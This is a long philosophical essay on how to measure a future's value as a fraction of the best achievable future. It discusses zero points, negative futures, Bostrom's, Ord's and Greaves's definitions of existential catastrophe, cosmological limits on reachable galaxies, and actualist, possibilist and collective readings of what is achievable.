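If zero is set at the worst feasible future, no feasible future can score below it. This scale also works for people who think extinction would be a good thing. But it makes every score depend on how bad things could get, and moral views differ enormously on this. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the worst future is as far below extinction as the best is above it on some views, and 10,000 times as far below on another. If extinction has a value of 0 and the best future 100, the worst future is at −100 on the first views and −1,000,000 on the other. With the worst future at −1,000,000, extinction scores 99.990%, and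 all futures better than extinction score between that and 100%, so almost every difference between good futures is a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

Setting the zero at the present world would make scores easy to interpret, since a positive score would mean an improvement on today. But the scale compares whole futures, and the present world is a single moment. In a diagram, MacAskill handles this by extending the main features of today's world for as long as the utopia he compares it with, and he counts only human lives. Including animals could change the result a great deal, because he and Moorhouse think the suffering of farm animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. The zero would also move every year, so a steadily improving civilization could keep the same score forever.

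An empty universe is the natural zero on the total view, because total wellbeing is zero when nobody exists. This zero does not depend on what aliens would do if humanity disappeared. However, measuring from it credits humanity with everything that happens elsewhere, which is why extinction scores 99.990% in the table. On some views, an empty universe has no defined value. Average wellbeing, for instance, is undefined for a population with no members.

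The philosopher John Broome's book *Weighing Lives* suggests a zero based on the level of lifetime wellbeing at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome calls this the neutral level for adding a life. If everyone lives at exactly this level, a population of any size is as good as no population. Where only wellbeing counts, this zero gives the same scores as using extinction, and it explains why extinction should be zero. It would also suit someone who thinks extinction is bad for a further reason, such as the loss of everything people have built, but does not want the zero to include that loss.

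The neutral level is hard to locate. Bykvist (2007) agrees with Broome that it makes no sense to compare how good a life is for a person with never existing, because someone who never exists has no wellbeing, not even zero. If so, the neutral level can't be defined as the point at which the two are equally good for the person. Broome puts it above zero wellbeing, and Vallentyne, in *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, describes it as vague.

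If the neutral level of wellbeing is vague, so is the fraction of the best feasible future's value that another future achieves. Suppose the best feasible future has 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 10 each, and an ordinary future has 100 billion with a wellbeing of 3. If the neutral level is 2, the ordinary future scores (3 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 12.5%. If the neutral level is 3, the score is 0%, and if it is 4, the score is −17%. Someone who knows only that the level lies between 2 and 4 cannot tell whether the ordinary future is better than extinction.

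Many people reject the idea of a single neutral level. In *The Neutral Level for Existence* (2004), a chapter of his book, Broome acknowledges that a single neutral level conflicts with the widespread intuition that adding people is generally neither good nor bad. On that intuition, a population at any of a wide range of levels of wellbeing could serve as the zero.

### Where the fraction breaks

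With extinction as the zero, the fraction gives sensible scores only if the best feasible future is much better than extinction. The next table shows how the scores of two bad futures, worth −50 and −100, change as the value of the best feasible future falls.

| Value of the best feasible future | Score of a future worth −50 | Score of a future worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −50% | −100% |
| 1 | −5,000% | −10,000% |
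| 0 | undefined | undefined |
| −10 | 500% | 1,000% |

In the second row, the scores are correct but not very useful, because they mostly reflect how small the best future's advantage over extinction is. In the third row, the formula divides by zero. In the last row, the worse future gets the higher score because both the numerator and the denominator are negative. The value shortfall has none of these problems. In the last row, it is 40 units for the better future and 90 for the worse one.

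Forethought's method does not allow for the last two rows. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in a footnote that one can choose the values of any two outcomes as long as the moral view ranks one strictly above the other. If the view ranks extinction above the best feasible future, no legitimate value function can give extinction 0 and that future 1, because this would reverse the ranking.

Several moral views lead to these cases. On strict negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts. Painless extinction leaves humanity with no suffering, so people's own lives can at best equal it. A future with people in it is better than extinction only if they prevent more suffering elsewhere, such as among wild animals, than they experience or cause. The best feasible future could therefore fall in any of the last three rows.

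An asymmetric person-affecting view leads more naturally to the second row. On such a view, creating a happy person does not make the world better, but creating a miserable one makes it worse. The billions of happy people in a great future add no value, so its advantage over extinction comes from the benefits to people already alive. If those benefits are worth 100 units, an ordinary future that provides them but also contains new misery worth −5,000 units scores −4,900%. Greaves lists person-affecting views and views that give strong priority to suffering among the reasons for doubting that early extinction would be very bad.

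The best feasible future can also be worse than extinction on a view that values happiness, if there is a limit to how much happiness can count. Suppose *n* stars of flourishing are worth *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), and suffering follows the same curve but weighs three times as much. A civilization with 10²² flourishing stars and one star of suffering is then worth almost exactly 1 − 3 × ½ = −0.5. With two stars of suffering, it is worth about 1 − 3 × ⅔ = −1. If every feasible future contained at least one star of suffering, the first civilization would be the baseline, and the second would score 200% despite being worse.

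The scale fails in a different way when goodness has an upper limit but the badness of suffering has none. The best feasible future may be clearly better than extinction, so every score has the right sign, but the average can still be absurd. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a view on which a happy society confined to the solar system is already close to the upper limit. Resources from about 10²² star systems could be used to make things bad, so the worst future would be more than 10²² times as far from zero as the best. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of that future would lower *F* by 10¹³ times the value of the best feasible future.

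On this view, survival has negative expected value unless the chance of the worst future is below about one in 10²². MacAskill and Moorhouse say that human survival could still be better than extinction if aliens would settle our part of the cosmos after we died out and would be more likely than us to create something terrible.

MacAskill and Trammell avoid these cases by assuming that *F* is positive. They acknowledge that it can still turn negative for someone who learns that they have just prevented a catastrophe. In their example of a well-run and a badly run world, suppose that surviving futures in the badly run world were worth −2% instead of 1%. *F* would start at 8.5%. Learning that a catastrophe had been averted would make the badly run world 95% likely. *F* would then be 0.05 × 19% − 0.95 × 2%, or about −1%, which means that letting the catastrophe happen would have been better.

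### Negative futures and very small scores

The toy model of value as a product of factors cannot represent futures worse than extinction, because each factor lies between 0 and 1. The objection is that serious moral errors could easily produce such futures. People might spread suffering wildlife to other planets, for example, or mistreat vast numbers of digital minds.

Suppose that four of the five factors still range from 0 to 1, but the fifth, perhaps the treatment of digital minds, ranges from −1 to 1. Half of all futures are then worse than extinction, and the expected value of the future falls from 0.031 to zero. The baseline, the 99.99th percentile, falls only from 0.641 to about 0.597. If the fifth factor can fall only to −0.5, a third of futures are negative and the expected value is 0.016, which is 2.5% of the new baseline, compared with 4.9% in the original model. Leaving out negative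 futures therefore distorts the baseline only slightly, but it can make the average future look much better than it is.

MacAskill places risks of astronomical suffering under Flourishing and says that they might be the top priority on some values, but his series concentrates on making good futures better. Allowing for uncertainty between moral views, he estimates that suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. If resources produce suffering as efficiently as happiness, then at a weight of 10, a future that devotes one eleventh of its resources to suffering and the rest to happiness is exactly as good as extinction. At a weight of 4, the share devoted to suffering is one fifth.

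A future can score close to zero without containing anything bad. Moorhouse warned forum readers against picturing such futures as empty, and suggested that even our own world, with all its pain and harm removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. If a continuation of the present world is worth 1 unit and the best feasible future is worth 10 billion, a future a thousand times as good as that continuation scores 0.00001%, which is the same as extinction's score when rounded to three decimal places.

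## Humanity's longterm potential as the best future still open

Writers on existential risk compared futures with a best case long before Forethought published its scale. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted a risk as existential if its outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, his 2013 paper, changed the second half of the definition to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Both definitions use potential as the baseline, because nobody can tell whether a civilization has lost most of its potential without some idea of how much it had.

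Bostrom's 2013 paper ties this baseline to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilization's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. Humanity could die out before that stage, stagnate permanently below it, or reach it and later ruin its prospects. It could also reach maturity but realize only a small part of the possible value, with no feasible way to correct this. Bostrom calls this outcome a flawed realization. One of his examples is a world in which machines without conscious experience replace biological minds.

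A flawed realization is therefore a future with a low fraction of achievable value, but where to set the cut-off is a matter of choice. For her own definition, Greaves suggests that a catastrophe might have to destroy 90% of the value at stake, but she also considers 50% reasonable. The choice affects Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. With a cut-off at 50%, futures with 51% and 100% of achievable value are both OK, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the better one. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects Maxipok, arguing that many other efforts rival existential risk reduction in expected value.

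The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. This covers extinction, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. Convergence Analysis, in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, notes that for Ord, animals and the successors of *Homo sapiens* count as well as humans.

For Ord, humanity's potential depends on the set of futures still open to it, including those that need technologies nobody has invented. He deliberately does not settle how this set determines a single value, but he sketches two options in an endnote. Potential could be the value of the best future still open, or the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy.

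Some critics think the word "potential" implies a particular vision of the future. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that a civilization living happily on Earth until the Sun dies could count as an existential catastrophe. If everyone stayed on Earth because they had come to believe that a larger population is no better, that change of mind would be the catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* describes Bostrom's definitions as techno-utopian, and versions based on expected value as very similar.

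The definitions do not specify what counts as "desirable". Someone who thinks a small, Earth-bound society is ideal can apply Bostrom's wording and give that society 100%. The criticism applies more strongly to anyone who counts galaxies and treats the total as humanity's potential, because they assume that more resources make for a better future.

### How much is within reach

The count of galaxies comes from cosmology. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant groups. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that this light can reach only places now within 16.5 billion light years of Earth, a region he calls the affectable universe.

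A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 1.9 × 10¹³ cubes, each a million light years on a side. Ord multiplies this by an estimate of 0.0009 galaxies per cube from Conselice and colleagues, gets about 17.5 billion galaxies, and rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. He puts the number of stars between 10²¹ and 10²³. Forethought's figures of 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars agree with his.

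Astronomers call the edge of this region the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places it at a redshift (the stretching of light from receding galaxies) of about 1.8, so most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* puts the limit for travel by rocket at a redshift of 1.7 one way and only 0.65 for a round trip. On Ord's figures, requiring that travellers be able to return halves the radius and leaves around 2 billion galaxies.

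Slower ships shrink the region further. A civilization that travels at a tenth of the speed of light reaches a tenth of the distance and a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies. If value is proportional to resources and the baseline assumes travel at the speed of light, this civilization cannot achieve more than 0.1% of the baseline's value, however well it uses what it reaches.

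Delay matters much less, because about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the total, become unreachable each year. The table gives Ord's estimates of the share lost by waiting and the equivalent number of galaxies, out of a total of 20 billion.

| Delay before setting out | Share lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 4 million |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 40 million |
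| 100 million years | 2% | 400 million |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 4 billion |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 16 billion |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | all but 55 |

The last 55 galaxies are the Local Group, which gravity holds together. In *The precipice*, Ord argues that the relative loss is what matters, so humanity has little reason to hurry. Suppose a civilization leaving today would realize 10% of the achievable value, and ten million years of preparation would raise this to 11%. The delay would put 0.2% of the galaxies out of reach, which would reduce the value realized only from 11% to 10.98%.

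The number of stars is also a poor guide to how much a civilization could do with them. Stars will emit less than 0.1% of their mass as starlight, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. If value were proportional to energy and engineers could harness the light from black holes, a civilization that captured only starlight, even all of it, would achieve less than 2% of the value its stars could provide.

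Delaying computation could make the best achievable future much more valuable. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could support a trillion times as much computation as today. He treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may never work at such low temperatures. If value depended on computation and the bound were achievable, a civilization that used its energy now would achieve only a trillionth of the possible value, even if it had every reachable star.

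All these estimates assume that dark energy, the unknown energy that makes the universe's expansion accelerate, keeps a constant density. Its pressure divided by its energy density is then −1, and measurements put the ratio within about 10% of that. With any ratio between −1 and −1/3, humanity could reach only a finite number of galaxies. Above −1/3, the expansion would not accelerate, so there would be no event horizon and perhaps no finite total to use as a baseline.

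### Three readings of potential

Physical limits on what a civilization could ever use do not determine how much potential it has left after a political disaster. Greaves compares three precise definitions of "potential", and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and the best possible future has a value of 100. Humanity's future has an expected value of 50, or 90 if humanity follows the best possible policy. Then a dictatorship takes over the world and makes the future about as bad as extinction, except for a 1% chance that people will overthrow it and recover their earlier prospects. Later, the regime hands enforcement to machines that nobody, including the rulers, can switch off.

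| | Best future still possible | Expected value | Expected value under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape | 100 | 0.5 | 90 |
| Machines that nobody can switch off | 100 | about 0 | about 0 |

If potential is the value of the best future still possible, it can fall but never rise, because an impossible future cannot become possible later. Greaves compares this with someone who skips a party and so misses a lifelong relationship with a person they would have met there, though they might still meet that person some other way. She doubts that anything ever becomes strictly impossible, because even after extinction a quantum fluctuation, a random event on the smallest physical scale, could in principle recreate humanity atom for atom. The first column therefore stays at 100 in the last row.

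Galaxies crossing the event horizon cause a loss of one part in 5 billion a year, which is not the kind of disaster the definitions were meant to capture. The loss looks like an exception because, if the standard cosmological model is right, no signal from Earth can ever reach those galaxies again.

Greaves finds it more natural to work with probabilities than to count only realistic possibilities, since a possibility's probability is what makes it realistic. Her example of a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown shows the same problem without quantum physics, because the best possible future is unchanged even though humanity is now very unlikely to reach it.

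Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already used a similar case against Bostrom's definition. If a regime with a slight chance of escape is not an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out the sort of event that people should try to prevent. If it is one and humanity later escapes, the "permanent" loss was temporary. They attribute this problem to treating potential as all or nothing. They instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, and by that standard the takeover destroys 99% of humanity's expected value.

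Ord's suggestion of assuming the best policy also accounts for probabilities, but Greaves thinks it excludes the disasters of most concern. A permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe because nobody expects humanity to act well under it. If we assume that humanity will follow the best policy, we have to assume that the rulers will step down, so the expected value stays at 90. On this reading, the loss counts only when no human choice could reverse it, as after extinction or once the machines are in control.

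Greaves therefore defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, where immediate and painless extinction counts as zero. An event that moves a lot of probability from very good futures to very bad ones can be a catastrophe even if it rules nothing out, and expected value is the standard way to measure such shifts. She thinks definitions based on potential are equivalent to hers when "potential" is given its most useful meaning.

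### Bad news and real losses

The expected value of the future can fall because the world gets worse or because someone learns that it was already bad. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one commenter gave the example of astronomers discovering a comet that is almost certain to hit the Earth. Expected value plummets when they discover it, so the discovery itself seems to count as the catastrophe. Another commenter noted that people could then "prevent" catastrophes by not looking for them.

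Cotton-Barratt and Ord had specified objective probabilities to avoid this result. The reply in the discussion is to imagine an outside observer who is well informed but does not know everything, much like the observer behind Forethought's percentile. Greaves considers a different kind of objective probability, such as the chance of "between one out of three and even" that President Kennedy gave to nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. It is unclear which theory should supply such chances. Fundamental physics is a poor candidate because, if its laws are deterministic, the actual future always had probability 1 and no event could lower expected value.

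Greaves prefers probabilities based on the available evidence, and separates news from losses by changing how an event affects those probabilities. In her example, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent while the population still hopes to overthrow it. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. If the future is worth 0 in that case and 50 otherwise, its expected value is 45. People then find strong evidence that the regime is permanent.

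Conditioning, the usual way of updating, uses the probability of permanence given the evidence. If that probability is 99%, expected value falls to 0.5 and the discovery appears to be a catastrophe. Greaves instead uses counterfactual imaging, which considers what would happen if the discovery took place, holding fixed everything the discovery does not cause. Finding evidence does not make a regime permanent, so the probability of permanence stays at 10%, the expected value stays at 45, and the catastrophe is the takeover rather than the discovery.

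A baseline recalculated by conditioning would fall from 45 to 0.5 and hide the bad news, much as a recalculated percentile would.

### What an expectation leaves out

Expected value suits Greaves's purpose of deciding which events are catastrophes. It is less suitable as the 100% mark for a whole future, because a future can be worth more than the expected value. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of a future worth 100 and a 90% chance of one worth 5. The expected value is 14.5, so the better future scores 690%, and the lesser one scores 34% even though it is worth only 5% as much as the better one.

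Like an updated percentile, an updated expectation hides damage. If bad government cut the chance of the better future from 10% to 1%, the lesser future's score would rise from 34% to 84%.

A small chance of a very good future can make up most of the expected value. In the example, an event that closed off the better future would destroy about two thirds of expected value, even though humanity had a 90% chance of ending up in the lesser future anyway. A commenter in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* doubted that such an event should count as a catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom has exactly this kind of event in mind, because a small chance of settling the galaxy and beyond may account for much of the value at stake.

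Greaves's argument against using the best possible future as a baseline is convincing when we measure how much value an event loses, and the escape hatch shows why. But it does not show that we should compare a finished future with an expected value. When we say that a civilization realized a tenth of what it could have, we are comparing it with something much better than what was likely, so an expected value cannot be the baseline.

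### The date of the baseline

Which futures are open changes over time. In one possible future, worth 6, people live in modest comfort under a world government that cannot be removed. The table compares this future with the best one open in 1900, the best one open today, and the best one that would be open once that government had locked itself in. All the values are invented, and the best futures exclude any that would require freak events such as quantum fluctuations.

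| Date of the baseline | Best future open | Score | Expected value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 120 | 5% | 20 | 30% |
| Today | 100 | 6% | 12 | 50% |
| After the lock-in | 8 | 75% | 5 | 120% |

Every row describes the same future. If we measure from 1900 or from today, nearly all the achievable value is lost. Measured from after the lock-in, the same future is close to the best still achievable and better than expected. The shortfall from the best case drops from 114 units to 2 only because the other 112 can no longer be achieved and are therefore not counted.

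If people update the baseline after each setback, the measure no longer shows the earlier losses. Suppose humanity loses half of its best remaining future in each of ten centuries, and at the end of each century is on course to realize 90% of what is left. The score would be 90% each time, but by the end the future would have less than 0.1% of the value that was possible at the start.

Updating the baseline has the opposite effect on later disasters, making them look larger. In the dictatorship example, the takeover destroyed 49.5 of the original 50 units of expected value, and the machines destroyed the remaining 0.5. The second loss is 1% of the original expectation but 100% of what was left. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that such a sequence contains two existential catastrophes. This makes sense for people living under the dictatorship, since the last half unit is all they can still protect,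 but a historian comparing the two events would want the original baseline.

Greaves discusses a related problem with past catastrophes. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known this since. By 2023 the evidence already includes the takeover, so taking it into account does not change expected value, and the takeover seems not to count as a catastrophe. One answer she offers is to judge an event by the probabilities that held before it happened. The equivalent for a score is to use one fixed date.

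A second date determines when value starts to count. In another of Greaves's examples, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century who are constantly tortured, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If the torture is worth −60 and everything after 2200 is worth 50, the future is worth −10 counted from today but 50 counted from 2200. Greaves adds the word "permanent" to her definition partly to exclude such cases. Leaving the torture out when calculating a fraction of achievable value would be a serious mistake, so the count should start no later than the date of the baseline.

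The physical part of the baseline has barely changed since 1900. About three galaxies move out of reach each year, so humanity has lost fewer than 400 of about 20 billion, and almost any real decline in the best open future must have other causes. Knowledge of the physical limits has changed far more. Forethought notes that around the 1920s cosmologists began to realize that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. A future measured against the universe as astronomers knew it in 1900 could have scored close to 100% while using less than a billionth of what was within reach.

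### Events that raise expected value

Prospects can also improve. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event an existential eucatastrophe if the expected value of the future is much greater after it than before. They take "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. If people overthrow the dictatorship, expected value rises a hundredfold, from 0.5 to 50. The takeover was still a catastrophe, but a later event made up for it.

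Their main historical example is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future. Multicellular life and intelligence may be others, if they were not inevitable. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a candidate, and mentions the successful settlement of space and "friendly" advanced AI as possible future ones.

If potential is the value of the best possible future, no event can raise it. Even the origin of life did not, because a planet on which life could arise already had all the potential that life would later bring. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that comparing humanity with its most optimistic potential, as Bostrom's definition does, makes the failure to achieve a eucatastrophe a catastrophe. By that standard, a planet where life could have arisen but never did would undergo a catastrophe lasting billions of years without any event taking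 place. They find it more natural to reserve the word "catastrophe" for events.

Whether an event counts as a catastrophe or a eucatastrophe depends on what people expected. Greaves describes a development that would make the future far better if it succeeded than if it failed. If the future is worth 100 after success and 10 after failure, and both are equally likely, the expected value is 55. Success then raises it by 45 units, or about 82%, and failure lowers it by the same amount. If success is already 99% likely, the expected value is 99.1, so success adds less than 1% and failure removes about 90%.

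If the baseline is an expected value, recalculating it after good fortune lowers a future's score, as it does when the baseline is a percentile. A future worth 20 would fall from 4,000% under the dictatorship to 40% once people had escaped.

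## Who must be able to achieve it, and on what knowledge

Humanity may be able to achieve a future that no single person or government could. That future may depend on people doing things they could do but won't, on strangers acting together, or on facts that nobody knows. Two examples from moral philosophy show why a definition of "achievable" must specify who is to achieve the future and what they know.

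### Professor Procrastinate

A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review the paper for an upcoming job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she agrees but doesn't write it, the student will get no offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to the philosopher Holly Goldman, who published it in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a version of it in an influential 1986 paper.

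Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 5. Philosophers disagree about what Procrastinate ought to do, and each of their views implies a baseline:

- Possibilism tells her to do whatever belongs to the best course of action she could follow over the rest of her life. She should agree, and the baseline is 10.
- Actualism compares what would in fact happen if she agreed with what would happen if she declined. She should decline, and the baseline is 5.
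- Securitism counts a course of action as an option only if she would carry it out given some intention she could form now. The baseline is 10 if a firm decision today would lead her to write the review, and 5 if she would put it off whatever she decided today.

If she declines, she achieves 50% of the possibilist baseline and 100% of the actualist one. Both sides can accept that she is able to write the review. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, actualists and possibilists can agree about everything a person is able to do and still disagree about which of those things are relevant options. A better theory of ability would therefore not settle which baseline to use.

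The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, give the example of Alice, whose ex-partner has invited her to a wedding. Going and staying sober is worth 20, staying at home to do research is worth 15, and going and getting drunk is worth −20. Under possibilism, she should accept, but if she did, she would get drunk. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to accept and stay sober, but also a conditional obligation to decline if she would not stay sober.

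This objection weakens possibilism more as advice than as a source of baselines. Someone can say that staying at home achieves 75% of what Alice could have achieved, and still urge her to stay at home.

Critics object that actualism lets people off too easily. Procrastinate escapes an obligation merely because she is unreliable. Her unreliability also raises her score. If she reformed and would write the review after agreeing to it, the actualist baseline would rise from 5 to 10, and her score for declining would fall from 100% to 50%. In a harsher example from the encyclopedia, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody. On the actualist baseline, killing one person earns a perfect score. Actualists reply that ignoring what people would really do causes too much harm. In Procrastinate's case, it would leave the student with the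 second-rate offer.

Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism yields both baselines. They write, in a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), that the right set of options depends on "exactly which question you want the answer to". If someone would not write a review after agreeing to, and her options are to agree or to decline, declining is best. If her options are complete plans, agreeing and then writing is best. She cannot do both, so the two verdicts seem to contradict each other. Their answer, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that she ought to decline only because she would not write the review. If she agreed and wrote it, it would no longer be true that she ought to have declined, and she would have done everything she ought to do.

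Securitism looks like a sensible compromise, and Douglas Portmore defends a version of it in *What Are Our Options?*. His version also requires the attitudes behind an act to be permissible. Suppose someone could make himself eat a healthy dinner tonight only by irrationally believing that his life depends on it. Then the healthy dinner is not among his options this afternoon. By the same rule, a future that people could reach only by believing something irrational would not count towards the baseline.

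Critics say that securitism also excuses people for their bad dispositions, as long as no present decision would overcome them. Its defenders answer that we should treat our own future choices like other people's if we cannot yet control them. But the baseline then changes as our control changes. In another version of the wedding case, Alice would waste the evening on video games even if she stayed at home intending to do research, and that outcome is worth 5. When the invitation arrives, the most she can secure is 5, so that is her baseline. Once she is at home, a decision to do research would be effective, so her baseline rises to 15, although she has done nothing wrong and learned nothing new. Cohen and Timmerman argue that actualism has the same problem.

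All three views usually assume that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do. *Probabilism* offers an alternative for people who think that free choices require an open future. If there is only a chance that she would write the review, one can compare the expected values of agreeing and declining. With a 30% chance, agreeing is worth 3 and declining is worth 5, so the baseline is 5. With a 60% chance, agreeing is worth 6, so the baseline rises to 6.

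The same dispute arises for humanity as a whole. Ord suggests measuring potential by the best possible policy, which is a possibilist approach. Greaves objects on actualist grounds that this assumes dictators will step down.

### What people could do together

Procrastinate has only herself to rely on. With two people, an outcome may be open to both together and to neither alone. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, discusses an example by the philosopher Donald Regan, in which you and I must each choose A or B. With invented values, the outcomes are:

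| | You do A | You do B |
|---|---|---|
| I do A | 6 | 0 |
| I do B | 0 | 10 |

Suppose we both do A, which produces a value of 6. If either of us had switched alone, the value would have dropped to 0, so each of us did the best possible thing given what the other did. The shortfall is therefore zero when measured person by person, but 4 when measured against the best we could have done together.

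Parfit compares such cases to a landscape in which better outcomes are higher ground. Here the two people stand on a lower peak, where any step by one of them leads down. If every outcome except both doing B were worth 0, they would instead be in a flat valley, where a step by one person changes nothing. Their joint shortfall would then be 10, but each person's would still be zero, so we would find no individual mistakes in either case.

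Parfit explains that when I ask what I should do, your choice is part of my circumstances, but when I ask what we should do, it is not. So each of us can act rightly while we together act wrongly, just as each of us can be weak while we together are strong. He does not think that the group deserves blame, or that it makes decisions over and above those of its members. He admits that his account treats the group as a moral agent, but says that if this makes no sense, his theory can do without it.

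The baseline depends greatly on whether humanity is an agent of this kind. Suppose the future turns out to be worth 30. The most any one government could have achieved, given what everyone else did, is 35. A few large states acting together could have achieved 60, and all of humanity could have achieved 100.

Blomberg and Petersson (2020) consider the objection that only something able to deliberate and make decisions can have a moral obligation. Humanity cannot do this, so if the objection is right, the best achievable future is the best that an actual decision-maker could bring about. If that decision-maker is a single government, the shortfall is 5. A future worth 100 was still possible, but nobody violated an obligation by not producing it.

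In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson defend a less demanding condition. People can have an obligation together only if each can see their situation from the group's perspective and deliberate about what they ought to do together. The leaders of a few large states could plausibly meet this condition, which would make the shortfall 30. It is less plausible that eight billion people could meet it for a plan that takes thousands of years.

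*Distributing Collective Obligation* goes further, arguing that even unorganized collections of people can have obligations. A member is excused from doing their part only if they reasonably doubt that others will do theirs and are themselves ready to act if the others do. If this applies to all of humanity, the baseline is 100 and the shortfall is 70. The baseline stays at 100 even if every individual has a good excuse, because it measures what people could achieve together rather than what each could do alone.

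I find no reason to think one of these figures is the true shortfall.

The figure of 5 reflects what a government did with the opportunities it had, and the figure of 70 what humanity as a whole did with its own.

Humanity also includes people not yet born, so Procrastinate's problem recurs on a larger scale. Suppose people alive today can either begin a project that is worth 100 if later generations finish it and 0 if they abandon it, or choose a modest project worth 40 that they can finish themselves. If later generations would abandon the larger project, the best future that humanity across all generations can achieve is worth 100, but the best that people alive today can achieve is worth only 40.

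People can also fall short because they cannot tell what others will do. In another of Parfit's examples, two rescuers who cannot communicate each choose between three actions. They save nine people if both choose the first, ten if both choose the second or both choose the third, and nobody if their choices differ. Because the second and third actions are indistinguishable, neither rescuer can tell which of them the other would pick. The sensible choice is therefore the first, the only one that stands out, although it means the tenth person dies.

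### The trapped miners

Ignorance causes the same loss in a case that Parfit credits to Regan. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) made it a standard example in the study of the word "ought". Flood water threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Rescuers consider both equally likely. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts will half fill, and the lowest miner will drown.

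| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers should block neither shaft, which saves nine lives. Someone who knew all the facts would save ten, so the rescuers' choice scores 90% against an all-knowing baseline, a shortfall of one life. Against the best choice on their evidence, it scores 100%. Parfit calls an act objectively right if it is what one ought to do knowing all the relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what one ought to do given what one has reason to believe. Blocking neither shaft is therefore subjectively right, even though it is certain to be objectively wrong.

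The missing life is also the value of knowing where the miners are. A way to locate them would raise the expected number saved from nine to ten, so it would be worth using if it led to less than one death on average. Weaker evidence that they are in shaft A would help only if it made the chance greater than 90%, because otherwise blocking A would save no more people on average than blocking neither shaft.

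With an evidence-based baseline, a lucky choice can score above 100%. Suppose rescuers recklessly block shaft A, and the miners happen to be there. The rescuers save ten people, or 111% of the nine whom the sensible choice would have saved. But the expected result of their choice was five, or 56% of the baseline. The 111% measures the outcome, while the 56% measures how well they chose, and a score that mixed the two would rate reckless choices highly whenever they succeeded.

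The two baselines are easy to confuse. Kolodny and MacFarlane accept that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. They also accept that the miners are in one or the other, but they deny that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. This requires them to give up modus ponens, the basic rule of logic that allows one to infer *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, still treats their case for giving up the rule, and for making "ought" relative to a body of information, as something that a theory of words like "ought" has to address. The parallel argument about baselines is sound, since saving ten is the best result wherever the miners are, but it doesn't identify any action that the rescuers could choose in order to reach that result.

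Knowing part of the objective answer may not help either. In *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, Muñoz and Spencer (2020) argue that if the rescuers objectively ought to block A, or objectively ought to block B, then they objectively ought to block a shaft, and that they can know this even though it would be terrible advice. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) replies that they cannot know this, because they might block the wrong shaft and kill everyone, and nobody ever objectively ought to do that. The dispute resembles the one about whether Procrastinate ought to agree, given that the best plan begins with agreeing. "Block a shaft" and "agree" have no fixed value until the rest of what happens is specified, and neither does a goal such as settling other planets, so a baseline has to be a complete future.

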